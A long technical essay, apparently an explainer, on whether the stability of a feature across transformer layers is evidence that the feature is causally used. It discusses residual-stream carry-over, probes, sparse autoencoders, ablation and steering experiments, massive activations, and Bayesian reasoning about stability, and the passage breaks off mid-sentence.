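# Is the Stability of a Feature Across Network Depth Evidence That It Is Causally Real?

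## Stable features, causal features and what would count as evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks use their internal activations and weights to compute their outputs. Most of it concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, and much of it involves looking for *features*, which are properties such as "this text is in French" or "this statement is false" that a network seems to represent internally. A transformer processes its input in a sequence of layers, and researchers often find that a feature looks much the same from one layer to the next. For instance, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched features between layers of the small language model GPT-2 Small. The pairs that persisted most strongly scored 0.68 for similarity of description, against 0.16 for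 the comparison pairs, and they interpreted this as preserved meaning. Such persistence may also suggest that a feature is real, in the sense that the network uses it. Whether it is evidence of a causal role depends on what "stable" and "causal" mean, and on how often features that do nothing are also stable.

### How a transformer passes information along

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 Small $d$ is 768 and there are 12 layers; in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from Google, $d$ is 3,584 and there are 42. The vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

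$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer contributes. That contribution has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions (so $F_\ell$ strictly depends on the streams there as well), and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

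$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

so the final vector is the initial one plus all that the layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this sum as central to interpretability, because it splits the computation into separate contributions. A layer has no way to erase part of the stream except by adding its negative.

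In most current models, attention and the MLP each normalise a copy of the stream before computing with it, rescaling the copy to a standard size without changing the stream itself. A component's effect on a layer therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the vector. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations on the ground that, for a fixed input, it is close to a simple rescaling, most of which neighbouring weights can absorb. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

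### Features and the tools for finding them

A *direction* is a unit vector $u$ in the residual stream, and the projection $u \cdot h$ is its strength in a given activation $h$. The word *feature* is less clearly defined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates components, where computation happens, from features, which it treats as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Barez and colleagues define features as causally relevant, which makes every stable feature causal by definition. Asking whether a stable feature is causal therefore requires a looser definition, in which a feature is a property that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction.

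Researchers look for features with *probes*, simple classifiers (usually linear) trained to predict a property from activations. They also use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), which are separate networks trained without labels. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The vector that a dictionary entry adds to this sum is its *decoder direction*.

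Other tools intervene on the network's computation. *Ablation* removes part of it and measures what changes. To ablate a single direction, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, giving $h + \alpha u$. *Activation patching* copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another.

### Four things that "stable across depth" can mean

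**The same vector.** A researcher estimates the feature's direction separately at each layer, often as the difference between the mean activation on texts with the property and on texts without it, and compares the estimates by their cosine. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, defines the directional stability of neighbouring layers as

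$$DS(\ell) = \left|u^{(\ell)} \cdot u^{(\ell-1)}\right|$$

A cosine similarity should be compared with the value expected for unrelated directions, which are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. In a 7-billion-parameter model studied by Gangloff (2026) in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, that value is typically about 0.017 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though the two vectors are about 73 degrees apart.

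Many features are not stable in this sense. Henry studied 17 concepts in 29 models, taking the range of layers around a peak in how well the model separates a concept and comparing the concept's direction at the start and end of that range. The mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that steering directions for the same feature have a cosine of about 0.5 when they are two layers apart, and close to the level expected for random directions when they are eight apart. One exception, a direction built from risk-taking personas, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart.

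Probes fitted separately to each layer can read the same property throughout the network, even if the vector representing it changes. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) used a separate direction at each of 28 layers to distinguish positive from negative examples. The chance that a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one was 0.992 at the start and 1 from about layer 18.

A toy case shows how this can hold while the vector changes completely. Suppose a stream has two coordinates and a property $y$ that is $+1$ for French text and $-1$ for English. On entry to some layer the stream is $(y, 0)$. The layer adds $(-y, y)$, so the stream becomes $(0, y)$. A probe on the first coordinate predicts $y$ perfectly before the layer, and a probe on the second does so after it, but the cosine between their directions is 0. Suppose the stream also has a third coordinate, holding some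 property $z$, that no layer reads or writes to. Its direction stays the same from the first layer to the last, with a cosine of 1, because the architecture copies activations forward by default. Changing its value has no effect on the model's output.

A feature can also be partly stable, with its direction drifting across layers while its similarities to other features stay nearly the same. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts in several language models and found that a concept's vectors at adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90, while the pattern of similarities among all the concepts matched between layers at 0.98 to 0.99. Much of the drift was a single transformation shared by all the vectors.

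With a separate SAE at each layer, a researcher can count an entry at layer 8 and an entry at layer 9 as the same dictionary feature if their decoder directions are close enough. Cho and colleagues use a cosine threshold of 0.3, three times the average for random pairs. Whether a feature persists in this sense depends on the matching rule and on two dictionaries that were trained separately.

A feature can be stable in its effect, which researchers test by intervening at several depths and checking whether the consequence is the same. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained probes on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-27B to predict which of two tasks it would choose. The probes predicted best at layer 32, and those from layers 25 to 53 transferred about equally well between personas. But adding each layer's own probe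 direction at that layer shifted the model's choices mainly between layers 17 and 26, with a peak at 23, and the effect collapsed above layer 35. This may be partly because the probes read the token that closes the prompt, whereas the steering acted on the tokens describing the tasks, and attention may already have moved the relevant information away from those tokens by the later layers. Still, anyone relying on the probes alone would have chosen the wrong layer for an intervention. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a starker example in the model Chameleon-7B, where a probe scored perfectly at every layer although the layers were not causally equivalent.

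Interpretability researchers also use "stability" to mean consistency across training runs or inputs, rather than across layers. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs should yield equivalent features across independent training runs, and Barez and colleagues score a finding as stable if it holds across new random seeds and paraphrased inputs. A feature could pass all of those tests and still exist at only one layer.

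### What "causal" means

A feature is causal here if changing its value, within the range it takes on real inputs, changes later computation or output in the way its description predicts. Each of the usual experiments tests part of this definition.

Necessity is the question of whether behaviour suffers when the feature is gone. For a component $S$ and a measure of performance $M$, Barez and colleagues score it as

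$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean } M \text{ with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{mean } M \text{ intact}}$$

so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% scores 0.25. They ask for a comparison with random components of matched size, since almost any damage has some effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an idea of the numbers. Removing a truth-related probe direction at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random SAE features flipped 0.7%. The same experiment contains a warning about geometry. The 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe direction accounted for flips on 6.8% of statements, and 16 features that were both aligned with it and had a strong influence on the output, by their gradients, accounted for 12.1%. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

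Sufficiency has two meanings in this literature. Barez and colleagues mean that the behaviour survives when everything outside the component takes on reference values. Researchers who steer models mean something much weaker, that adding the direction produces more of the behaviour. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses the weaker sense and notes that it does not imply logical sufficiency. Redundant copies of a signal cannot mask the effect of adding it, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to ablation. Steering can also have very large effects. Gilg and colleagues moved the probability that Gemma chose the steered task from about 0.01 to about 0.99 with additions of at most 6% of the stream's average length, and a random direction of equal size had no effect.

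Steering can also change a measurement without changing the behaviour. When Gangloff added the vector for a mathematical concept as the model wrote, the text's score on that vector rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but a second model, used as a judge, detected essentially no more of the concept in the text. Inserting one sentence that used the concept raised the score by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the judge detected the change. For these concepts, the vector used to read the concept is nearly perpendicular to the vector that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name.

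Neither experiment quite establishes that the network uses the feature on ordinary inputs. If a direction's strength on real text always stays between −1 and 1, pushing it to 20 may produce dramatic output, but this shows only that later layers respond to values they never otherwise receive. Patching is better because the inserted value comes from a real run, but no real input may produce that value in combination with the rest of the activation.

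The information a probe reads can also differ from the information that drives the output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), ablating the parts of the network that fed only the probe made its score collapse but barely changed the model's behaviour. Ablating the parts that fed only the output flipped the generated text every time but barely changed the probe's score. Barez and colleagues mention that this can happen when activations hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer accesses.

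### Six levels of claim

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature by what a researcher has to show for each:

1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts the feature from the activation better than a specified predictor that does not use the activation.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one, recovers the feature's value to within a stated error.
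3. **Identification.** The researcher has recovered the feature's actual direction, up to sign and scale.
4. **Functional substitution.** Putting a reconstruction in place of the activation preserves the model's behaviour downstream.
5. **Causal deployment.** Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The account in terms of features predicts the results of new interventions, ones it was not fitted to.

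They stress that this is not a hierarchy in which each level implies the ones below it. A feature's value can be accessible even when its direction is not identifiable, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the computation that produced it. Recovering a direction also does not establish how the network uses it.

None of the six mentions depth. A probe that works at thirty layers establishes accessibility at each of them, but not causal deployment. A vector that stays the same across thirty layers does not provide thirty independent measurements if each layer received it from the one before. Experiments that intervene may also fail to establish causal deployment, depending on the outcome they measure. Henry ablated concept directions and reduced the separation between the two classes of text by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for random directions, and calls the directions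 causal. That separation is a distance between activations, so the result shows that the direction carries the difference between the classes, but it does not measure the effect on the model's output.

### When stability is evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Call a direction "inert" if it is not causal. Bayes' theorem then gives

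$$\frac{P(\text{causal} \mid \text{stable})}{P(\text{inert} \mid \text{stable})} = \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{causal})}{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{inert})} \times \frac{P(\text{causal})}{P(\text{inert})}$$

Stability contributes only the first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio. Even if nearly every causal feature is stable, we cannot tell whether stability is evidence that a feature is causal without knowing what proportion of inert directions are also stable.

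For illustration, suppose that 30% of the directions a method finds are causal, and that 95% of causal directions and 90% of inert ones are stable across some stretch of layers. Among 1,000 directions, 285 are then stable and causal, and 630 are stable and inert. Learning that a direction is stable raises the probability that it is causal from 30% to 285/915, or about 31%. If only 20% of inert directions were stable, it would raise the probability to 67%.

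With the original numbers, the researcher would learn more from instability than from stability. Only 15 causal and 70 inert directions fail to persist, so finding that a direction is unstable lowers the probability that it is causal from 30% to about 18%. If networks tend to transform the features they use and leave the others alone, the ratio falls below 1 and stability is evidence against a causal role.

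A long run of stable layers can make up for a weak ratio only to the extent that the layers are independent. If 95% and 90% were the chances of surviving a single layer, and each layer were an independent trial, twenty stable layers in a row would raise the probability from 30% to about 56%. But a direction that has survived ten layers because nothing writes to it will probably survive the eleventh for the same reason, so the later layers add much less evidence than independent trials would.

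Few measurements of the two probabilities exist, but Gangloff's work contains something close to one. It compares real concepts with 20 pseudo-concepts, each built from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. The pseudo-concepts' vectors had the same cosine between adjacent layers, 0.88 to 0.90, as those of real concepts. This kind of stability therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for distinguishing a concept from a random grouping of texts. The comparison is limited because each vector was computed from the same texts at every layer, so sampling noise also persisted, and because the network may still use a vector that carries no concept.

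Henry's results depend on the choice of comparison. Probes from the layer where a concept's direction had settled beat probes from the layer of peak separation in 341 of 493 cases, but they beat probes from control layers at matched depth in only 263 of 493, no better than chance. Henry concludes that the advantage came from probing later in the network rather than from stability. A raw rate of persistence among causal features could mislead in the same way. Interpreting it requires the rate for inert directions in the same network over the same layers, and the architecture is the place to start in estimating that rate.

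## How the residual stream preserves directions by default

A direction in a transformer can stay stable across depth even if later layers do nothing with it, largely because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

### The cosine that copying alone produces

Let $r = \|F_\ell\| / \|h_\ell\|$ be the length of a layer's update relative to the stream it joins, and suppose the update is perpendicular to the stream. Then $h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1} = \|h_\ell\|^2$, and by Pythagoras the new length is $\|h_\ell\|\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so

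$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

Now suppose every later update has the same relative size and is perpendicular to everything already in the stream, including the original $h_\ell$. The inner product with $h_\ell$ stays at $\|h_\ell\|^2$ while the length grows by the same factor at each layer, which gives

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+k}) = (1+r^2)^{-k/2}.$$

For $r = 0.3$, the cosine similarity is 0.96 between adjacent layers and 0.65 between layers ten apart. A network whose layers added only noise of this size would have almost the same values, because random updates would be nearly perpendicular to the stream.

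Dropping the assumption of perpendicular updates changes the adjacent-layer figure very little. If $c$ is the cosine between the update and the stream, the general formula is

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}},$$

and for $r < 1$ its lowest possible value is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With $r = 0.3$ that is 0.954. A layer whose update is 30% as long as the stream cannot turn the stream by more than about 17.5 degrees, whatever it computes. A high cosine between adjacent layers is thus mostly a measurement of how small the updates are. Over longer gaps there is no such guarantee, since ten turns of 17.5 degrees in the same plane would nearly reverse the vector.

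The same algebra applies when a researcher estimates a feature's direction as a difference of means. If $\Delta_\ell$ is that difference at layer $\ell$, then $\Delta_{\ell+1}$ is $\Delta_\ell$ plus the corresponding difference between the layer's mean updates. Here $r$ is the length of the difference between mean updates divided by the length of $\Delta_\ell$. Gangloff's concept vectors, with adjacent cosines of 0.88 to 0.90, correspond to an $r$ of about 0.5. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* reports a cosine of 0.5 at two layers apart, which corresponds to $r = 1$. This predicts a cosine of 0.06 at eight layers apart, where the paper reports similarity close to chance.

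The persona direction in the same study decays much more slowly than this. At the other directions' rate, its cosine at 14 to 16 layers apart would have been below 0.01, but it was 0.4 to 0.5. A direction's raw cosine is much less informative than a comparison with others in the same network, and the persona direction clearly persists more than the others do. But $r$ could be small either because later layers use the persona direction and keep writing it, or because they leave it unchanged.

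### An unused direction that outlasts a used one

A hypothetical 12-layer network tracks two yes-or-no properties of a text, $a$ and $b$, each with the value $+1$ or $-1$. Layer 5 writes $a$ along a direction $u$ and $b$ along a perpendicular direction $v$. No later layer reads or changes $u$. Layer 8 reads $v$ and copies $b$ onto a third direction $w$, the only one that affects the output. Layer 9 then erases the $v$ component by adding its negative.

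| Strength along | After layers 5–7 | After layer 8 | After layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $v$ | $b$ | $b$ | 0 |
| $w$ | 0 | $b$ | $b$ |

A simple stability score is the fraction of layers, from layer 5 to the end, after which the original direction still holds its property. Direction $u$ scores 8 out of 8 and $v$ scores 4 out of 8. But flipping $a$ never changes the output, while flipping the value on $v$ before layer 8 reverses it, so the inert direction gets the higher score. Fitting a new probe at each layer doesn't distinguish them either, because the probes recover both properties perfectly throughout, reading $b$ first from $v$ and later from $w$.

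If layer 9 had left $v$ alone, $v$ would also have scored 8 out of 8, even though it would have been causal only until layer 8 and a leftover after that. Flipping $v$ at layer 7 would have reversed the output, and flipping it at layer 10 would have done nothing, although the vector is identical at both layers. Later layers in real models sometimes erase earlier contributions, but the architecture doesn't force them to, and training puts little pressure on them to remove a leftover that doesn't harm the predictions.

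The example is idealised because it treats $u$ as completely inert. In a real model, inertness is a matter of degree. Layers normalise the stream before reading it, so even a direction that no weight picks up adds to the length they divide by. Ablating $u$ would shorten the stream and so slightly strengthen every other component after normalisation.

### Dilution as the stream grows

Normalisation also means that a direction can persist perfectly and still fade from the layers' point of reading. Leaving aside learned scales and the subtraction of the mean, a layer reads

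$$\hat h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

so what it receives along $u$ depends on the share $u \cdot h / \|h\|$. Suppose the projection onto $u$ is 5 when the stream has length 10, and the stream then grows to length 100 while the projection stays at 5. The share falls from 0.5 to 0.05. In a model with 768 dimensions, the normalised component falls from about 13.9 to about 1.4, and a neuron that needs a value of 5 along $u$ in order to fire would respond early in the network and not later.

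If the residual stream's projection onto a feature's direction $u$ stays at 5 while the stream's norm grows from 10 to 100, the feature's share of the stream falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Keeping the share at 0.5 would require later layers to add 45 to the projection. A constant share in a growing stream is therefore a sign that layers keep writing the feature, while a constant projection is not. The cosine between the feature's directions at two layers doesn't show this dilution, because the researcher scales both directions to unit length before comparing them. A diluted feature may still have an effect late in the network, since a later layer may have larger weights along $u$ that make up for the smaller input.

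Under the perpendicular model, dilution and the decay of the cosine are the same thing. With $r = 0.3$, the stream grows by a factor of 1.54 over ten layers, so a fixed projection's share falls to 65% of its original value. The stream would take about 53 layers to grow tenfold.

In Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 24 layers, small changes to the stream's length raised the prediction loss much less than equally large changes to its direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) displaced the stream by a fixed distance at each of layers 8 to 15, where its length was typically 15 to 25. They either rotated the vector without changing its length or rescaled it without changing its direction. For a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009, a ratio they put at 42.9. The ratio fell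 to 1.4 for a displacement of 20.

Length still mattered considerably, though. On a test of subject–verb agreement, moving the stream a distance of 5 by rescaling it lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotating it the same distance lowered accuracy by 1.6. This is probably because rescaling barely changes what the next layer computes, but changes the size of the existing stream relative to the update the layer adds, so later layers receive a different mixture. The pattern held in a larger Pythia model, but Vardhan and Teja found different behaviour in models that use another form of normalisation, so the numbers don't apply directly to those models.

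### Measurements with and without skip connections

The term $h_\ell$ in the update equation is the *skip connection*, the path that carries the stream past a layer's computation unchanged. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much similarity it produces in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the cosine between the streams at consecutive layers was about 0.99 from the second layer onward. It was above 0.95 in all seven sizes they tested. They also found that the stream was much longer than the updates from either attention or the MLP, as the baseline requires. If the updates were perpendicular to the stream, a cosine of 0.99 would imply an $r$ of about 0.14. To make the models run faster, Liu and colleagues used the stream's slow change to predict, from the input to one layer, which parts of the next layer they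 could skip.

Those cosines describe the whole stream. To compare layers more generally, researchers often use *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of inputs is at each of two layers, then scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree. Rotating all the activations at a layer leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied CKA to a 62-layer image classifier with skip connections. Activations taken just after an addition, which hold the accumulated sum, resembled those after other additions, while activations from inside the blocks, before the addition, did not resemble one another in this way.

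In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained two image networks with the same architecture, one on labelled pictures and the other to recognise altered versions of the same picture without labels. The networks' residual streams were similar at matching depths in the early and middle layers, but beyond the first few layers the updates added to those streams were not. Similar residual streams are therefore weak evidence that two networks do similar things at a given layer.

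Skip connections preserve both information and the coordinates that hold it. A layer without one can rotate its whole representation, and the next layer's weights can compensate, so the network loses no information even though every direction has changed. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) compared two nine-layer MLP networks that classified handwritten digits. In the network with skip connections, CKA and ordinary cosine similarity agreed on how similar each layer was to the last, and both matched the accuracy of the final classifier when applied to earlier layers. In the network without them, CKA could be high where cosine similarity and accuracy were low, a difference the paper attributes to rotation. The stability of a vector, as opposed to the information it carries, is largely a product of skip connections.

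Jiang and colleagues also found, in an image transformer, that similarity falls as layers get farther apart, and that representations in distant layers can be almost perpendicular. They derive this fall from the assumption that training leads the representation to move in a straight line from its first state to its last. Every update would then point the same way, whereas the updates in the baseline above are perpendicular. Both models predict that similarity falls with distance, so we learn little about what the layers are doing by observing it.

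The most direct intervention is to remove a skip connection. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained several image transformers, each without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little CKA similarity to the layers after it, whereas the layers of the usual model are similar throughout. Yet removing the connections from a block in the middle of the network lowered performance by only 4%. A network can evidently perform nearly as well without the cross-layer similarity of a standard model, so that similarity can't be a good measure of what the task requires.

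Raghu and colleagues also found that carry-over varies within a single network. In the first half of the network, the skip connection dominated at the special token the model uses for its final classification, while the image-patch tokens received comparatively large updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed. A single baseline for the whole model could therefore be too low at some positions and too high at others.

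High similarity between layers can also appear in networks without skip connections, and the clearest example weakens the inference from stability to importance. Kornblith and colleagues built ordinary convolutional image classifiers of increasing depth. Accuracy rose from 93.9% at 10 layers to 94.8% at 18, then fell to 91.3% at 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. Probes fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway up, so the long stable stretch of layers added nothing useful to the classification.

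An untrained network would be a natural control for all of these comparisons, because its layers add updates but have learned nothing. Kornblith and colleagues plot the similarities between layers of untrained convolutional networks but give no numerical values. For a claim about a language model, the relevant control is an untrained transformer of the same design, tested with the same measure and texts.

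### When a few coordinates determine the cosine

The cosine between $x$ and $y$ is a sum over coordinates, with coordinate $i$ contributing $x_i y_i / (\|x\|\|y\|)$. If one coordinate is very large, it alone can determine the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in four early transformer language models, comparing random pairs of tokens within a layer. Between one and five of the 768 coordinates dominated the cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.981, and a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of it.

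They compared tokens and not layers, but the arithmetic is the same. In XLNet's last layer one coordinate averaged 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose a layer copied that coordinate exactly and replaced the remaining 767 with unrelated values. Those 767 have a combined length of only about 21, so the cosine between the old stream and the new one would be

$$\frac{180^2}{180^2 + 21.3^2} \approx 0.986.$$

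A raw cosine near 0.99 is compatible with both almost no change and almost total change, so a layer that had replaced nearly everything would look as stable as one of the layers in OPT-175B.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether these coordinates matter to the model by setting each coordinate to zero in turn and measuring the shift in the predicted distribution over words. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on the predictions was milder in BERT. To correct for it, they standardise each coordinate before computing any cosine, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The previous section's direction estimates are differences of means, which already cancel a constant coordinate but not one that varies a lot.

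Some very large coordinates do matter. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four values in the stream of LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, that were thousands of times larger than the median. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. All of them appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that such values have exceeded 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format, in Gemma-3, a newer model family from Google.

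By any measure of vector stability these would rank near the top. Sun and colleagues intervened on them in two ways at the layer where they first appear:

| Intervention in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Mean accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set the massive activations to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set them to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

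Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect on performance. The model therefore needs the massive activations, but it performs just as well when they don't vary with the text, so they work like a constant term. Tokens that have them attract most of the attention in later layers. Models that Sun and colleagues trained with explicit constant terms in the attention mechanism did not develop massive activations.

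This feature is stable across depth and necessary, but it represents no concept. It also shows why the definition of "causal" has to include the range of values on real inputs. The largest activation has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so zero is far outside its normal range. Setting it to zero would show that the model needs the feature, while replacing it with its mean would show that its variation is irrelevant. Both conclusions would be correct, but only the second bears on whether later layers can get information about the text from this coordinate.

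*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the onset of massive activations to the MLP of one particular layer. A single coordinate of that MLP's input, in a fixed position for each model, controls whether they appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, a few columns of the MLP's output matrix dominate the output, and those columns already have the shape of the massive activations. The model writes the activations essentially once, and the residual connections then carry them forward by addition, so they stay constant for nearly thirty layers.

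Depth may partly explain why the ablations were harmless in GPT-2 but catastrophic in LLaMA2, though the models and possibly the kinds of coordinate also differ. Timkey and van Schijndel ablated in the last four layers, where few or no attention layers remain to be affected, whereas Sun and colleagues ablated near the beginning. As with $v$ in the toy network, a test late in the model can miss a role that ended earlier.

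### Addition does not make the network linear

Researchers sometimes defend steering, or reading intermediate activations as if they were final ones, on the ground that the residual stream is linear. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what it is supposed to be linear with respect to. A late activation is certainly a sum of earlier contributions, each with weight 1. But suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ at layer $q$. If primes mark the values after this change, the stream at a later layer becomes

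$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{j=q}^{\ell-1} \left[F_j(h'_j) - F_j(h_j)\right].$$

The added copy of $v$ is still there, as carry-over predicts. The last term is the response of every layer in between. It isn't a simple function of $v$, because normalisation and the MLPs are nonlinear and attention also draws on other positions. We therefore can't infer what $v$ does from the fact that it persists.

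Hewitt adds that a network without skip connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, because its current activation is also a weighted sum of all earlier contributions, with weight 1 on the most recent and 0 on the rest. Each MLP begins with a linear map, but this map ignores no directions if its matrix has full rank. This is another reason why a perfectly unread direction like $u$ is an idealisation.

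The Pythia experiment illustrates how large the response term can be. Vardhan and Teja applied rotations of size 5 at each of layers 8 to 15, and the total displacement at layer 15 was 35.9. Carry-over alone would have kept it at 35.9, but it reached 123.8 by the last layer, so most of the final displacement came from later layers reacting to the disturbance.

Hewitt accepts that additive interventions often work, and suggests that skip connections may make it easier for networks to learn functions in which additive changes propagate well. But Hewitt asks researchers to justify their methods with evidence that they work, not by appeal to the architecture. The architecture explains why a vector persists across layers, which makes its persistence weaker evidence that the network uses it, but it cannot show that a persisting vector has no effect.

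### A theory of invariant subspaces

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to derive feature directions from the architecture. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, they argue that transformers pass information through linear interfaces, and that any feature passing through one must occupy the same subspace in every context. These interfaces are the unembedding matrix and the part of an attention head that determines what it copies between positions. The researchers assume that the stream is additive, that these interfaces act on it as linear maps, and that the model uses the same weights at every position. The second assumption ignores the normalisation before each interface.

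The central definition is that of a "communicable" feature $f$. Several contexts must share a value of $f$, and some fixed vector $\phi$ must recover that value through the interface $W$ in every context $c$:

$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)).$$

Now let $w_f = W^\top \phi$. If two contexts have the same value of $f$, then $w_f \cdot h(c_1) = w_f \cdot h(c_2)$, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w_f$. Contexts with different values of $f$ must therefore differ along $w_f$, which is the same for every context. This is the core of the proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the definition, which already assumes that one fixed linear readout succeeds everywhere.

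The theorem says that if a linear readout works in all contexts at a given layer, then a context-independent direction exists at that layer. It does not show that the direction persists across layers, because nothing in the proof relates $w_f$ at layer 10 to $w_f$ at layer 20. In the earlier toy case where the French-or-English property moves from one coordinate to another, each layer has a fixed readout that works perfectly, but the two readouts are perpendicular.

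The definition requires only that some $\phi$ could recover the feature, not that any part of the model computes with that $\phi$. This is a very weak requirement for the unembedding. The matrix has far more rows than the stream has dimensions, and if it has full rank, every direction in the stream equals $W^\top \phi$ for some $\phi$. A feature being communicable through the unembedding then means only that an exact linear probe can read it.

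The supporting experiments test the geometry but not its effect on behaviour. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, Saurez and colleagues compared the activation for a word such as "France" with those for phrases that only allude to it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the word's activation was closer to phrases of its own class than to phrases of other classes. This supports the idea that directions are shared across contexts, but Saurez and colleagues did not change the directions and measure how the model's behaviour changed.

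In another experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded too. A nonlinear readout can evidently use information that has no single linear direction. Ordinary transformers contain nonlinear readouts at every layer, in their MLPs and in the computation of which tokens attend to which. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features working through nonlinear gating may lack the invariance they derive.

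## Reasons a persistent feature might be one the network uses

Although carry-over allows an unused feature to last as long as a used one, a network might keep rewriting the features it uses or erase those it no longer uses. In either case, a feature's presence at many layers would be some evidence that the network uses it.

### Agreement among independent measurements

Scientists often accept that something exists because unrelated methods detect it. We see and feel the edge of a table in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls something "robust" if it stays the same across independent methods of detection, and treats robustness as a criterion of reality. Khalili, in more recent work on when scientists should believe in the entities they study, also requires the methods to be independent.

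Layers are not independent detectors of a feature, because each one passes its stream on to the next. Wimsatt warns that robustness is illusory when the methods turn out not to be independent, so a feature that probes can find at thirty layers may only look robust in this sense. In one of Wimsatt's examples, scientists sharpened pictures of Mars by combining many exposures, so that the random noise averaged out while the planet's features added up. This would not have worked with thirty photocopies of a single exposure, because every copy would have had the same noise.

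Layers fall somewhere between fresh exposures and photocopies. Gangloff's pseudo-concept vectors, which are largely sampling noise, give a rough idea of where, with their cosine of about 0.89 between adjacent layers. Suppose that the errors in two readings $k$ layers apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, with $\rho = 0.89$. Averaging the readings from $n$ layers then reduces the error as much as averaging

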